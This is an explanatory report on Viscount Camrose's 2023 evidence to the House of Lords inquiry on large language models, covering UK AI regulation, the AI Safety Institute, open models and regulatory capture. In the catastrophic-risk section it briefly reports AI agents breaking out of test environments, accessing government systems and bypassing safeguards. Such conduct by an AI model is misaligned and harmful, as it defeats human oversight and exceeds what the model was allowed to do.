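# Viscount Camrose's evidence to the Lords inquiry on large language models, November and December 2023

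## The inquiry, the hearing and the government's AI strategy

Viscount Camrose was the United Kingdom's minister for AI and intellectual property in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. On 28 November 2023 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was close to finishing an inquiry into large language models (LLMs). These are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language; the best known at the time were those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Two officials from his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), answered questions with him: Lizzie Greenhalgh, deputy director for AI regulation, and Sam Cannicott, deputy director for AI capability. This was his only hearing, and the December evidence is a letter he sent to the committee's chair on 8 December.

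### The committee and its inquiry

A Lords select committee is a cross-party group of members that the House appoints to investigate a subject. It can take evidence in public, publish findings and make recommendations. By convention the government replies in writing, but ministers do not have to adopt the recommendations. The Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. Its chair at the time was Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative.

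The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted to know what the UK had to do over the next one to three years to respond to the opportunities and risks of LLMs. In its call for evidence, it asked how the models were likely to develop, whether the government's existing plans dealt with them adequately, whether regulators had enough expertise and money, and how the British approach compared with those of the EU, the US and China. Members heard 41 expert witnesses and took more than 900 pages of written evidence before publishing their report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Camrose was the last witness to appear in public. His session covers questions Q130 to Q145 in the official transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

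The main dates, from UK Parliament's *Large language models* publication list, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | The inquiry opens |
| 28 November 2023 | Camrose, Greenhalgh and Cannicott give oral evidence |
| 8 December 2023 | Camrose writes to the chair (letter published 9 January 2024) |
| 12 December 2023 | The chair writes to Camrose |
| 16 January 2024 | Camrose writes to the chair again (letter published 25 January) |
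| 2 February 2024 | The committee publishes its report |
| 2 May 2024 | Publication of the government's response and of the chair's reply to it |
| 16 May 2024 | The Secretary of State answers the chair's reply |
| 21 November 2024 | The House of Lords debates the report |

The letter of 8 December followed from the witnesses' promise at the hearing to send figures they did not have with them. Baroness Harding of Winscombe had asked how the new AI Safety Institute divided its budget between staff and equipment, and the committee later cited the letter for that breakdown.

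### From the White Paper to the AI Safety Institute

Much of the questioning concerned a plan that DSIT had published in March 2023 under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, usually known as the AI White Paper. The government had decided against creating a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, each within its own sector:

- safety, security and robustness
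- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no statutory force, although the government expected it might later require regulators by law to have regard to them. Teams inside DSIT, called "central functions" in the White Paper, would assess risks across the economy and support and co-ordinate the regulators. The plan did not cover copyright, computing power or skills. Business groups broadly liked its flexibility. Critics, including the National Union of Journalists, thought the government was expecting too much of regulators and putting off decisions.

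On 29 March 2023 the government also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the broad class of adaptable AI systems to which LLMs belong. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million and a remit that included safety, the adoption of safe models and "sovereign capabilities". In June Sunak announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety, and DSIT chose the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. In September the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, with "frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It said it chose the new name to recognise the taskforce's role in evaluating risk.

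Sunak announced on 26 October that a permanent AI Safety Institute would take over from the taskforce. Michelle Donelan (2023), the Secretary of State at DSIT, wrote to the committee about the change in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's job was to test advanced models and carry out safety research. Two other parts of the taskforce's original mission, boosting the use of AI in the public sector and strengthening UK capabilities, stayed in DSIT as "policy functions". Labour ministers later narrowed the institute's public description again. Kyle (2025), writing as Secretary of State, said its new name, the AI Security Institute, better reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

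### Safety against innovation

Stowell began her questions on strategy, at Q131, by saying that the White Paper had focused on opportunity but that the government had talked mostly of safety and risk after the taskforce was set up. She asked whether the government aimed to make the UK a hub for safety or to capitalise on the technology.

Camrose answered that there "may be a false dichotomy between regulation, safety and innovation". He said LLMs were primarily an opportunity, but people would adopt AI only if it was safe and deserved their trust, so safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation". This is hard to dispute as a general claim, but it does not settle how a government should divide its money, specialists and the prime minister's time between safety and innovation. Stowell pressed him on that, asking whether he would at least accept that the emphasis had moved very much towards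 safety since March.

"I do acknowledge that," Camrose replied. He said the tone of the White Paper, "if not the substance", had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. Since then, he said, so much of the department's effort had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that much of what ministers said was necessarily about safety. By this account, the policy had been balanced throughout, but the government had failed to describe it evenly. In its report, the committee wrote that he had acknowledged that the "tone" of the government's work "had veered between innovation and risk". This combines two separate remarks. In the transcript, he used "tone" to describe the White Paper and said that "the language", in general, "veers".

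Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had said much the same an hour earlier, according to the transcript of her session, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). When Lord Kamall put the idea of a pivot to her, she said she could see where the comment came from, given how much of the summer her part of government had spent on the summit. She named three things to keep in balance: present harms such as bias and misinformation, longer-term dangers, and "the massive opportunities". She said plenty of people in government were keen to strike that balance.

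Other witnesses saw a substantive change. Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and was letting earlier work on skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors lapse. Hogarth's evidence is also in tension with Camrose's. He spoke of "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and advocated addressing it before one could "really start to think about the opportunities". That order is defensible, but it puts security ahead of opportunities.

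### The end of the AI Council

On 7 July 2023 DSIT announced the end of the AI Council, a group of outside experts set up in 2019 to advise ministers and promote the growth and use of AI. In September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit working on responsible uses of data and AI. Stowell asked Camrose about a suggestion that ministers had turned to a taskforce because the council had failed to alert them to how quickly AI was developing.

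Camrose rejected that as unfair and gave two reasons of his own. The members had reached the end of their agreed terms. The format of quarterly meetings was also too slow, because the department was "always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the previous one". Former members and others now formed a pool of experts whom officials could consult as needed. His explanation depends mainly on the second reason, since the government could have appointed new members when the old ones' terms ended.

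Stowell returned to the subject at Q136, asking whether Hall was right. Hall had told the committee that the council wrote to the responsible minister in 2022, and had disputed what people had since said in public about its work. Camrose did not address the letter. He said that the department had been "absolutely reliant" on the council in writing the White Paper, and that it would not be fair to say the council had failed to supply up-to-date information. Greenhalgh went further and credited the council, along with other experts, with insights that had driven the creation of the taskforce. When Stowell said it was strange that the opposite impression had come from government, Camrose called it "certainly unfortunate". The written record supports the council, as the documents the committee cited include a draft council memo on LLMs from December 2022 and a council paper of April 2023, *The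 UK Foundation Models Opportunity*.

The Bishop of Leeds asked who would now speak for ethics, and whether the institute had ethicists working with it. Camrose did not know. Cannicott said that the institute would need ethicists for its work on harms to society, such as manipulation, and that a couple of former members of the data ethics board were already closely involved. The bishop thought this was a "utilitarian understanding of ethics". The committee later urged the government to appoint advisers to the institute from outside the security field, including ethicists and social scientists. The government replied that the institute had formed partnerships with ethicists and researchers who study society, and would appoint "a diverse range of sociotechnical experts".

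### The committee's finding and the government's reply

The committee supported the White Paper's overall approach and praised the summit as a significant achievement. But it concluded in paragraph 80 that the government was "not striking the right balance between innovation and risk" and that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". The committee also called for mandatory tests of the riskiest models in the same report, so it was not asking for less safety work.

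The committee argued that a country cannot lead on safety for long without a strong industry. Dr Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that works on open models, had told them that the skills people gain from building commercial models are often the ones that safety work needs most. The Royal Academy of Engineering had warned that the UK would lose influence over international standards if it failed to become a hub for developing and using AI. If the best engineers and academics went abroad, the government would have fewer experts to draw on and would depend on a handful of overseas firms. The committee therefore asked ministers for a more positive vision of LLMs, prominent progress reports on the ten-year National AI Strategy of 2021, and funding decisions that favoured responsible innovation.

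The committee also listed some of the evidence on the other side: a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI, public research funding for universities, fellowships, and a programme called BridgeAI to help businesses adopt the technology. The government based its reply on similar items. Donelan (2024), in a letter of 17 April enclosing the formal response, wrote that getting the balance right was "a key priority" and put investment in AI at more than £3.5 billion over a decade. That total included £1.5 billion for computing infrastructure, £290 million for skills and £100 million for the AI Safety Institute.

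The government had a fair case on money, since it had committed far more to computing than to the institute. But a ten-year total is weak evidence about a change that the committee dated to between April 2023 and January 2024. Stowell (2024) made a similar point in her reply of 2 May, when she welcomed the initiatives and observed that many "were conceived before the shift we identified". She also noted that the response showed more common ground than the government's first comment to the media, in which the government had said it did "not accept" the findings. Donelan (2024) wrote again on 16 May and thanked the committee for recognising the government's "strategic focus on ensuring a balanced approach". The committee had recognised particular programmes but had not withdrawn its criticism of the strategy.

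When the House debated the report in November 2024, Labour was in office and Camrose spoke from the opposition benches. *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (House of Lords, 2024) records him calling the report "compelling, balanced and, in my opinion, excellent".

### A model for the government's own use

The committee was worried about dependence on foreign firms, so it asked whether the state should have an LLM of its own. At Q132 Stowell said the government could build a "sovereign" model from scratch, at great cost, or commission a developer to make one for official use with public sector data. That data would then not have to pass to an international company's model.

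Camrose said that the government could see the advantages "in principle" but had to "wait for the evidence" before deciding whether to acquire a model or use other people's. He said the decision would depend on what the coming models could do, which sectors they could help, and whether there were uses the market would not serve on favourable terms. Models running on newer chips would start to emerge "over the next year", and he expected a range of possibilities then. The committee cited this answer when it reported that he expected further advice in early 2024, but nothing in the transcript is that definite. Meanwhile, individual departments were looking at their own uses, and schools and health were discussed most often.

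Camrose argued that delay would do little harm, because with computing power in public hands the UK could choose to acquire a model later. The government had committed £900 million to computing power and added another £500 million in the Autumn Statement the week before, for centres in Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh. These plans did not extend to manufacturing chips. Asked by Harding about the British processor company Graphcore, Camrose said that trying to create a semiconductor foundry would be "extremely risky" and would cost tens of billions of pounds.

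The committee was readier to act. It compared three routes to an in-house model:

- **Buying an existing commercial model** would be quick and cheap, but would leave the government with too little oversight of safeguards, bias and data privacy, and dependent on the supplier.
- **Building one from scratch** would give more control, at the price of a risky and expensive research effort to which the government might be poorly suited.
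- **Commissioning one** would divide the work. The government would set the safety and ethical standards, and an outside developer would train the model and license it to run on secure government infrastructure in the UK.

Departments could then adapt smaller versions to their own needs. The committee's indicative cost figures came from Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. They were $300 million to $600 million to build and maintain the infrastructure for an LLM, or $40 million to $100 million to rent the computing power to train one, if that much was available to rent. Members thought it too early to use LLMs in the legal system or critical national infrastructure. They advised the government to explore the feasibility of a sovereign model, and suggested that the third route "might work best".

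The government declined. In the response that Donelan sent, it wrote that the market for LLM tools was immature and changing very fast, so developing a sovereign LLM was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" for the time being. It would work on improving openly available models for official use and keep the question under review, including the considerable cost of the infrastructure. This response addressed the weakest of the three options, building a model from scratch, which the committee had itself advised against. The government did not separately assess commissioning one.

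Much of the computing power Camrose had relied on did not arrive as planned. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's commitments, saying that no one had set the money aside. The cut included an £800 million exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and the £500 million that he had cited from the Autumn Statement. The smaller projects in Bristol and Cambridge survived, and in June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million.

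Labour also spoke of sovereignty. On 22 January 2026, in an exchange recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence*, the government's spokesperson told peers that the government was investing £500 million "in our sovereign AI capabilities", and described growth zones where private companies could invest and turn ideas into products. This policy covers British AI capacity in general, so it is broader than the model for government use that Stowell had asked Camrose about.

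## Regulation and safety testing

At Q134 to Q141, the committee asked how the UK would control the risks of LLMs without a new regulator or a new law. Camrose and his officials said the existing regulators, the central functions in DSIT and the AI Safety Institute would divide the work. They said Parliament might legislate later, once the government had better evidence.

### The regulators and their support

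Camrose called the existing regulators "the teeth" of the system. He said that they understood the setting in which people used AI, and that what was permissible for a police force might not be for a marketing organisation. He argued that relying on them let the government act quickly, because it did not have to set up many new bodies. He said this approach also let the government adapt as the technology changed and reduced the risk of giving two bodies the same job.

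The central AI risk function was a team that supported regulators by looking for emerging risks and advising them on improving their capability. Greenhalgh said it considered all AI risks, including those arising from how people adopted the technology. The institute focused more narrowly on frontier models. Camrose said that, besides testing and research, it would exchange information with other countries and organisations. Cannicott said its work would inform the rest of the system by giving the government an independent view of what models could do, which at the time only the companies really understood.

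Baroness Harding asked whom a regulator should approach for technical help. Greenhalgh replied that DSIT had set up the risk function first and was still establishing the parts to support regulators and help them share knowledge. Eight months after the White Paper, the government was therefore still building the support its plan relied on. In its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted officials from two regulators about this support. Dr Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom, the communications regulator, was unsure what "shape that will take", and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office said regulators were "keen to see progress".

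Harding also asked about the institute's funding, which she understood to be £100 million a year. Camrose put it at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, on condition that the institute could show it was adding value. Most would go on people, and some on computing power and secure premises. Greenhalgh did not know the risk function's budget and offered to write, and Camrose's *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (2024) followed on 8 December. According to the committee's report, the department said the central functions had 23 staff in total. Ten evaluated risk, and the other 13 worked on analysis, co-ordination with regulators and delivery.

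The contrast between £400 million and 23 people is striking but inexact, since one figure is a budget for several years and the other a headcount. The institute was also small at first: by April 2024 it had recruited 30 technical experts. But the 23 had to support a system of about 90 regulators, many of which had little expertise of their own. The committee had written to ten of them, and their answers included these full-time equivalents:

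| Regulator | Specialists in AI governance or regulation | Data scientists and similar staff |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | Not stated |
| Ofcom | 0 | 60 |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |

Not all the regulators counted their staff in the same way. Ofcom, for example, had no dedicated governance staff but drew on more than 20 people for related work. The equality commission was in the most serious position, because it expected growing difficulties with biased AI systems but had no specialists to examine them and lacked the money to pursue legal remedies. The committee called the pace of setting up the central functions "inadequate" and attributed the delay to the government's choice of priorities.

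### Legislation and the voluntary commitments

The Bishop of Leeds asked at Q137 whether the government would support mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Camrose said it had "no philosophical objection of any kind to legislation", provided that knowledge and evidence supported it. He said such evidence did not yet exist anywhere in the world for frontier AI. He gave no timetable, but suspected that "binding requirements" on both regulators and companies would inevitably come. The committee's report quotes both remarks accurately but cites Q143, where Camrose used a similar phrase about copyright, instead of Q137.

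Camrose's position was coherent, and the committee shared some of his caution about legislating early. Its weakness was that he never said what evidence would justify legislation, so the government could always answer calls for it by saying that it needed to learn more.

Until then the government relied on voluntary commitments. Camrose said that the largest AI laboratories had "all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models" for evaluation. He thought this would allow officials to test and improve measures while keeping the industry's support. The committee found more limited public commitments. Sunak had said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early access to their models for research and safety purposes, and the Bletchley summit had produced pledges to put more emphasis on testing.

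Greenhalgh made the best argument for starting with voluntary agreements. Legislation "can take a while", she said, but under such agreements the institute could "crack on with things right now". That is a good reason to begin without a law, but the government could have drafted one while the institute got on with testing.

### When a developer refuses

The bishop then asked what sanction a business would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that the company might well be breaking an existing rule and could face the existing sanctions. If it was not, he said, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence" that the government needed to regulate, and quickly.

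The institute might find a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model shortly before its release and ask the developer to wait. If the developer refused, a medical or financial regulator might have no grounds to intervene, because nobody would yet have used the model in its field. The developer would not have failed a compulsory test, because there is none. Under Camrose's approach, ministers would treat the refusal as evidence that a law was needed and begin work on one, but the developer could release the model in the meantime. If the public could download it, no later law could recover every copy.

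The committee could find no clear powers to make a company comply with safety requirements before release. It also saw few ways to order a developer to recall a model, or to make a website take down a dangerous one it hosted. Some bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive, had comparable powers over other products, but these were not designed for LLMs. The slowness of legislation, which Greenhalgh pointed out, makes the problem worse, because a government that starts drafting only after a refusal is unlikely to be able to "move quickly".

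Voluntary agreements also covered only the companies that had signed them. When Stowell asked at Q141 whether any Chinese firms had signed, Camrose replied, "No, not with us, anyway." Most of the companies on his list were American, and the exception he named was Mistral AI of France. The committee thought it naive to assume that only friendly countries would produce high-risk models. It added that even friendly companies could change, because the people with whom the government made agreements could lose their positions overnight, as the recent turmoil over OpenAI's leadership had shown.

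A British law could control which models companies offered in the UK, but it could not make a laboratory in China submit a model for testing before releasing it elsewhere.

### Who is liable for harm

Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie raised a related problem at Q140. If developers hand over their models early and regulators look for harm much later, everyone may think safety is someone else's responsibility. Camrose agreed that LLMs would "cloud the issue of liability" and admitted that his understanding of the subject was fairly limited. He said the institute was looking into it, although none of the purposes he had just listed for the institute involved the law.

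One company may train an AI model, another adapt it, and a third sell the finished service. Microsoft told the committee that developers could not reduce the risks of the many later uses they could barely see. Dr Zoë Webster of BT, by contrast, feared that BT would have to answer for faults in a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on" or how the developer had tested it. She thought this uncertainty was already holding back adoption.

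Professor John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the University of York, compared liability for LLMs with liability in aviation, where the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as faulty maintenance. He did not think the comparison was exact, because other companies often customise LLMs, but he said the subject was "far too complex to transfer liability to the user". He suggested that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, should examine liability. The committee adopted his suggestion and asked the government for an initial position and a timetable.

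### What the committee recommended

The committee took a similar view to Camrose on legislation in general. It said that extensive primary legislation aimed only at LLMs was "not currently appropriate", because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Some witnesses had wanted to move sooner. Professor Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School said developers should not have a "free pass", and noted that governments had managed to regulate other technical fields, such as medicine and aviation. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries said that hasty rules could discourage useful work, but that if ministers waited for harm to appear, they might spend years trying to undo established business models.

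The committee departed from the government over the most powerful models. It called for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models", and said companies should share the results with the government. Ministers should have clear powers to:

- require companies to comply with safety recommendations
- suspend the release of a model
- order a recall, or tell platforms to take a model down, where there was a credible threat to public safety

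The committee recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information and carry out audits, with penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. These powers would need some basis in law, so the committee was in effect proposing a narrow statute while rejecting a broad one. It also wanted the central functions to publish guidance on problems that no single sector covered.

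A practical objection is that no adequate test existed. McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had said that there were not yet AI tests comparable with even the first stage of a medicine trial. It was also unclear which models to include. The committee considered size, computing power, cost and capability, and found none a perfect guide. It proposed that the institute work with industry, regulators and the public to develop a combination of measures that would change over time. This is a reasonable way to decide which models to include, but it would not have produced a reliable pass mark straight away. The powers to obtain information and suspend a release were easier to justify immediately because they did not depend on a perfect test.

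### The estimate of catastrophic risk

The case for those powers depended partly on how soon the committee expected serious harm. The committee defined a catastrophic risk as one that might cause more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion of financial damage. It judged that such events were not likely within three years but that nobody could rule them out. It considered the most plausible to be the release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools, and the failure of critical infrastructure connected to a model. There were no agreed warning signs for any of these, and the committee asked the institute to develop some as an immediate priority.

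The three years end in February 2027. No AI incident on that scale had occurred in the UK by early December 2026, so the estimate has held up so far. But one of the precursors has advanced a long way since early 2024, when the committee reported research suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks largely on their own. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards. Later that month the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*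 (2026). These incidents support the committee's warning that capabilities could improve suddenly and that the government needed to see this coming, though they do not show that the committee should have predicted a catastrophe.

The committee was more dismissive of existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life. It called wider concerns about this "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers from more urgent problems. One member, Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, was uncomfortable with the report's optimism. He told the House of Lords in November 2024 that he had expressed a dissenting view at the time because some implications of the science worried him.

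### The Conservative government's replies

Four days after the committee reported, the government published its response to the White Paper consultation. Donelan (2024) accepted in a letter to parliamentarians, *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Response*, that every country would eventually need to legislate, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". The government set out its early thinking on binding requirements for the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. It also announced a steering committee to co-ordinate regulators and asked them to publish their plans for AI by April. It gave them £10 million to improve their expertise, or about £110,000 each if divided evenly among 90 regulators.

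In the formal reply to the committee, published on 2 May, Donelan agreed that a law solely for LLMs would be premature. She went a little further than Camrose on the developers of the most capable models, saying that "some binding measures will ultimately be required". The government did not commit to mandatory tests or to powers of suspension and recall. It acknowledged that £10 million would not solve every problem and promised to review gaps in the regulators' powers. Greenhalgh had told the committee to expect a published register of AI risks about a year after the White Paper, or around March 2024, but the government was still developing it in April.

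The reply gave the most detail on liability. In their early work, officials had found that the law did not allocate responsibility along the supply chain in a way that reduced risk. Businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for faults they could neither understand nor correct, while it could be hard to hold developers to account. These findings largely supported Webster's complaint. The government had engaged legal experts to review the question but did not take up the proposal to refer it to the Law Commission. It promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year, but the Conservatives lost the general election in July.

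In her further letter of 16 May, Donelan said that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It could tell ministers that a model was dangerous, but neither the institute nor ministers had a specific power to stop the model's release.

### Access to models and the law since 2024

Camrose had spoken as if access to the companies' models was already settled. In the debate of November 2024, a year after the hearing, Lord Vallance of Balham, a Labour minister at DSIT, told the House of Lords that the institute had secured "privileged access" and was testing models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, both before and after release. That week it had published a detailed report on its pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Vallance's statement shows that the arrangement worked with at least these three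 companies, but not that they were already giving full access when Camrose spoke, or that every company on Camrose's list later did so.

In a written answer to the House of Lords in May 2024, Camrose said the institute would publish its findings "where it is appropriate to do so", taking account of commercial secrets and national security. Both are legitimate reasons to withhold a result, but withholding results makes it hard for Parliament to judge whether companies are keeping their promises.

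Vallance also said that Labour would introduce binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models, and would put the institute on a statutory footing. Yet when peers asked about mandatory safety tests, he defended the voluntary model as "the correct one" because it made large companies want to work with the institute. Stowell supported tests for the riskiest models but warned that a low threshold would cover too many businesses and hold back newcomers. Camrose, speaking for the opposition, still wanted sector regulators to do most of the regulating, with central support. He was open to combining the central functions in a single AI body but did not think it essential.

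The promised law still did not exist in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee also found that the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, still depended on voluntary co-operation. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, of safety evidence before release, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment. It also considered the arrangements for liability and redress inadequate. The Lords committee had recommended action on several of these points in February 2024.

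The institute's standing has nonetheless grown. Camrose had wanted it to be the UK's main link with other countries on AI safety, and in March 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the institute had agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and co-ordinated an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. After Burnham became prime minister later that year, he abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports Lord Tarassenko's worry that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers over companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate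 path" as calls for regulation grew.

On 12 October 2026 the government announced "a suite of measures" against the dangers of more powerful AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ministers had still not settled on a wider approach, and Breese (2026) reported that month in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that they were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November Burnham urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants an agreement through the G20 in 2027. The same day, The Straits Times reported the institute's assessment that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more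 powerful systems.

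## Open models, competition and regulatory capture

Voluntary safety testing brought officials into close contact with a small number of AI companies. At Q141 Stowell asked what arrangements DSIT had made for "avoiding regulatory capture by the industry", and how Camrose felt about the issue as minister. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

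### Market entry and independent officials

Camrose replied that the government would not have done a good job if the winners in AI were "simply the same companies that succeeded previously", according to the transcript published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He described no safeguard inside his department, but said the government was looking at ways to remove barriers for smaller firms. It could build up skills in the UK, give start-ups access to computing power, and persuade people that AI was trustworthy, which would create demand for new companies' products.

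Stowell had asked about the independence of officials, but Camrose answered about market entry. If officials asked engineers from a large AI company to help write a safety standard, the standard might require tests that only a company with a big compliance team could afford. A start-up with subsidised computing power would still face that cost. Conversely, a regulator could stay independent even in a market of only two or three firms. To guard against capture, a department has to control who advises it, know what interests those advisers have, and let others criticise a draft before it becomes policy. Of Camrose's measures, only the one on skills helps with this, because more specialists in the UK would give the government more people to consult or hire.

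Camrose himself raised the criticism that most of the AI companies at the Bletchley Park summit were large. He said this was "purely a function" of their being closest to producing frontier models. That is a fair way to choose guests for a summit on frontier AI, but if officials always consult the most capable developers, the same few firms will advise on every question about advanced AI, and officials can come to depend on them without any lobbying. As some evidence of wider contact, Camrose had told Lord Kamall earlier in the session that ministers held 100 individual engagements before the summit and had promised to keep talking to innovators, academics and civil society.

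### Open and closed models

Camrose also presented open models as an opportunity for smaller companies. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values its developer adjusts during training. Developers of open models publish the weights so that others can download and adapt the models, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access through their own services. Many releases fall in between, and developers also differ in how much code and training data they publish.

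Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, explained their commercial appeal at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's first hearing, in September 2023. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to develop, which was "an insurmountable barrier to entry". With an open model, a small firm can build on training that someone else has paid for. When Meta released its open Llama 2 model, Stability AI adapted it within days, and the adapted version was downloaded about 300,000 times in a month.

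When Stowell asked whether the government was open to open source, Camrose said it was "open to evidence on open source". He said the government would be "very much in favour" of open source if it could freeze AI at its current level. But he worried that models would become an order of magnitude more powerful, making it much more serious if open ones got into the wrong hands. He saw safety arguments on both sides, as well as innovation arguments, and agreed that the government was still "wrestling with" the question.

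This position depends on a threshold that Camrose did not define, and waiting for evidence of misuse would mean setting it too late. Google DeepMind told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that once a model is openly available, people can get round any safeguards and its capabilities spread irreversibly. The committee noted in its report that some open models could already be trained on rented computers in six hours for a few hundred dollars, and that no central registry recorded where released models had come from. The government therefore needed a way to judge a powerful model before its release.

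Supporters of openness also made a safety argument. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, said that openness made models more transparent and let a wider community improve them. Microsoft and Google generally supported open technology but wanted more guardrails for powerful LLMs. The committee remarked that the companies' interests partly shaped these arguments, since those with the most advanced closed models had the most to lose from free alternatives. It added that closed models could also be leaked or stolen, because hackers, spies and disgruntled employees had breached well-protected systems before. In a market of mostly closed models, many businesses would be exposed to a failure at one supplier.

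The committee concluded that the UK would gain most from a mixture of open and closed models. It accepted in paragraph 148 that the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models was a credible security risk, but thought that banning them entirely would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". The Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that developers would host many of these models overseas. Instead of a ban, the committee asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, standardise the documentation developers should provide, and review which kinds of model were safe to release with their code, weights and training data. These requests were more specific than anything Camrose had offered, although the institute would still have to work out the threshold for safe release.

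### Who warned of capture

In paragraphs 43 to 49, the committee described several ways regulatory capture could happen. Companies might lobby for favourable rules. Officials without technical knowledge might rely on a narrow pool of private experts when writing policies and standards. They might also fall into groupthink, where they stop challenging a view because everyone around them shares it. Any of these can produce rules that keep new competitors out, even if everyone acts in good faith.

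Ian Hogarth's evidence at the September hearing showed how little expertise the government had at first. When he arrived at DSIT to lead the taskforce, he said, it had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later he had recruited ten specialists, competing with private employers who offered ten times as much pay. He wanted the state to assess advanced models itself so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". State assessment is a real protection against capture, but Baroness Harding was concerned about groupthink. She pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and no one from civil society, and thought he was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that the board already included national security officials and a practising GP, and that he would announce more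 members.

Several of those who warned the committee had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said large AI businesses must not be able to use "speculative claims of AI risk" to form a cartel under government protection. It invests in start-ups, which would find it harder than large companies to afford compliance with strict rules. Brooks warned mainly about market concentration, and his company stood to benefit from the policy he proposed. The Open Markets Institute had no product to sell, but its purpose is to campaign against concentrated corporate power. It feared that dominant firms would use their wealth to influence regulation and distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks".

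Professor Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge was harder to place on one side. He had worked at Amazon and served on the disbanded AI Council, and he held a professorship named after DeepMind, but he told the committee he was speaking independently. He said big technology companies wanted closed systems because they did not want to be disrupted, and he saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". In the same answer he accepted that there were "serious and important points" about security and access by bad actors. His warning is more persuasive than those from investors and developers because he acknowledged the case against openness and had no obvious commercial reason to play it down.

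The committee found that the risk of capture was "real and growing", and the conditions described in its evidence support that finding. Officials needed expertise that companies had and expected to need more of it. The industry was also organising itself, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic leading the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta and IBM backing the AI Alliance, which favoured "open science". In the United States, large technology firms were reportedly paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI.

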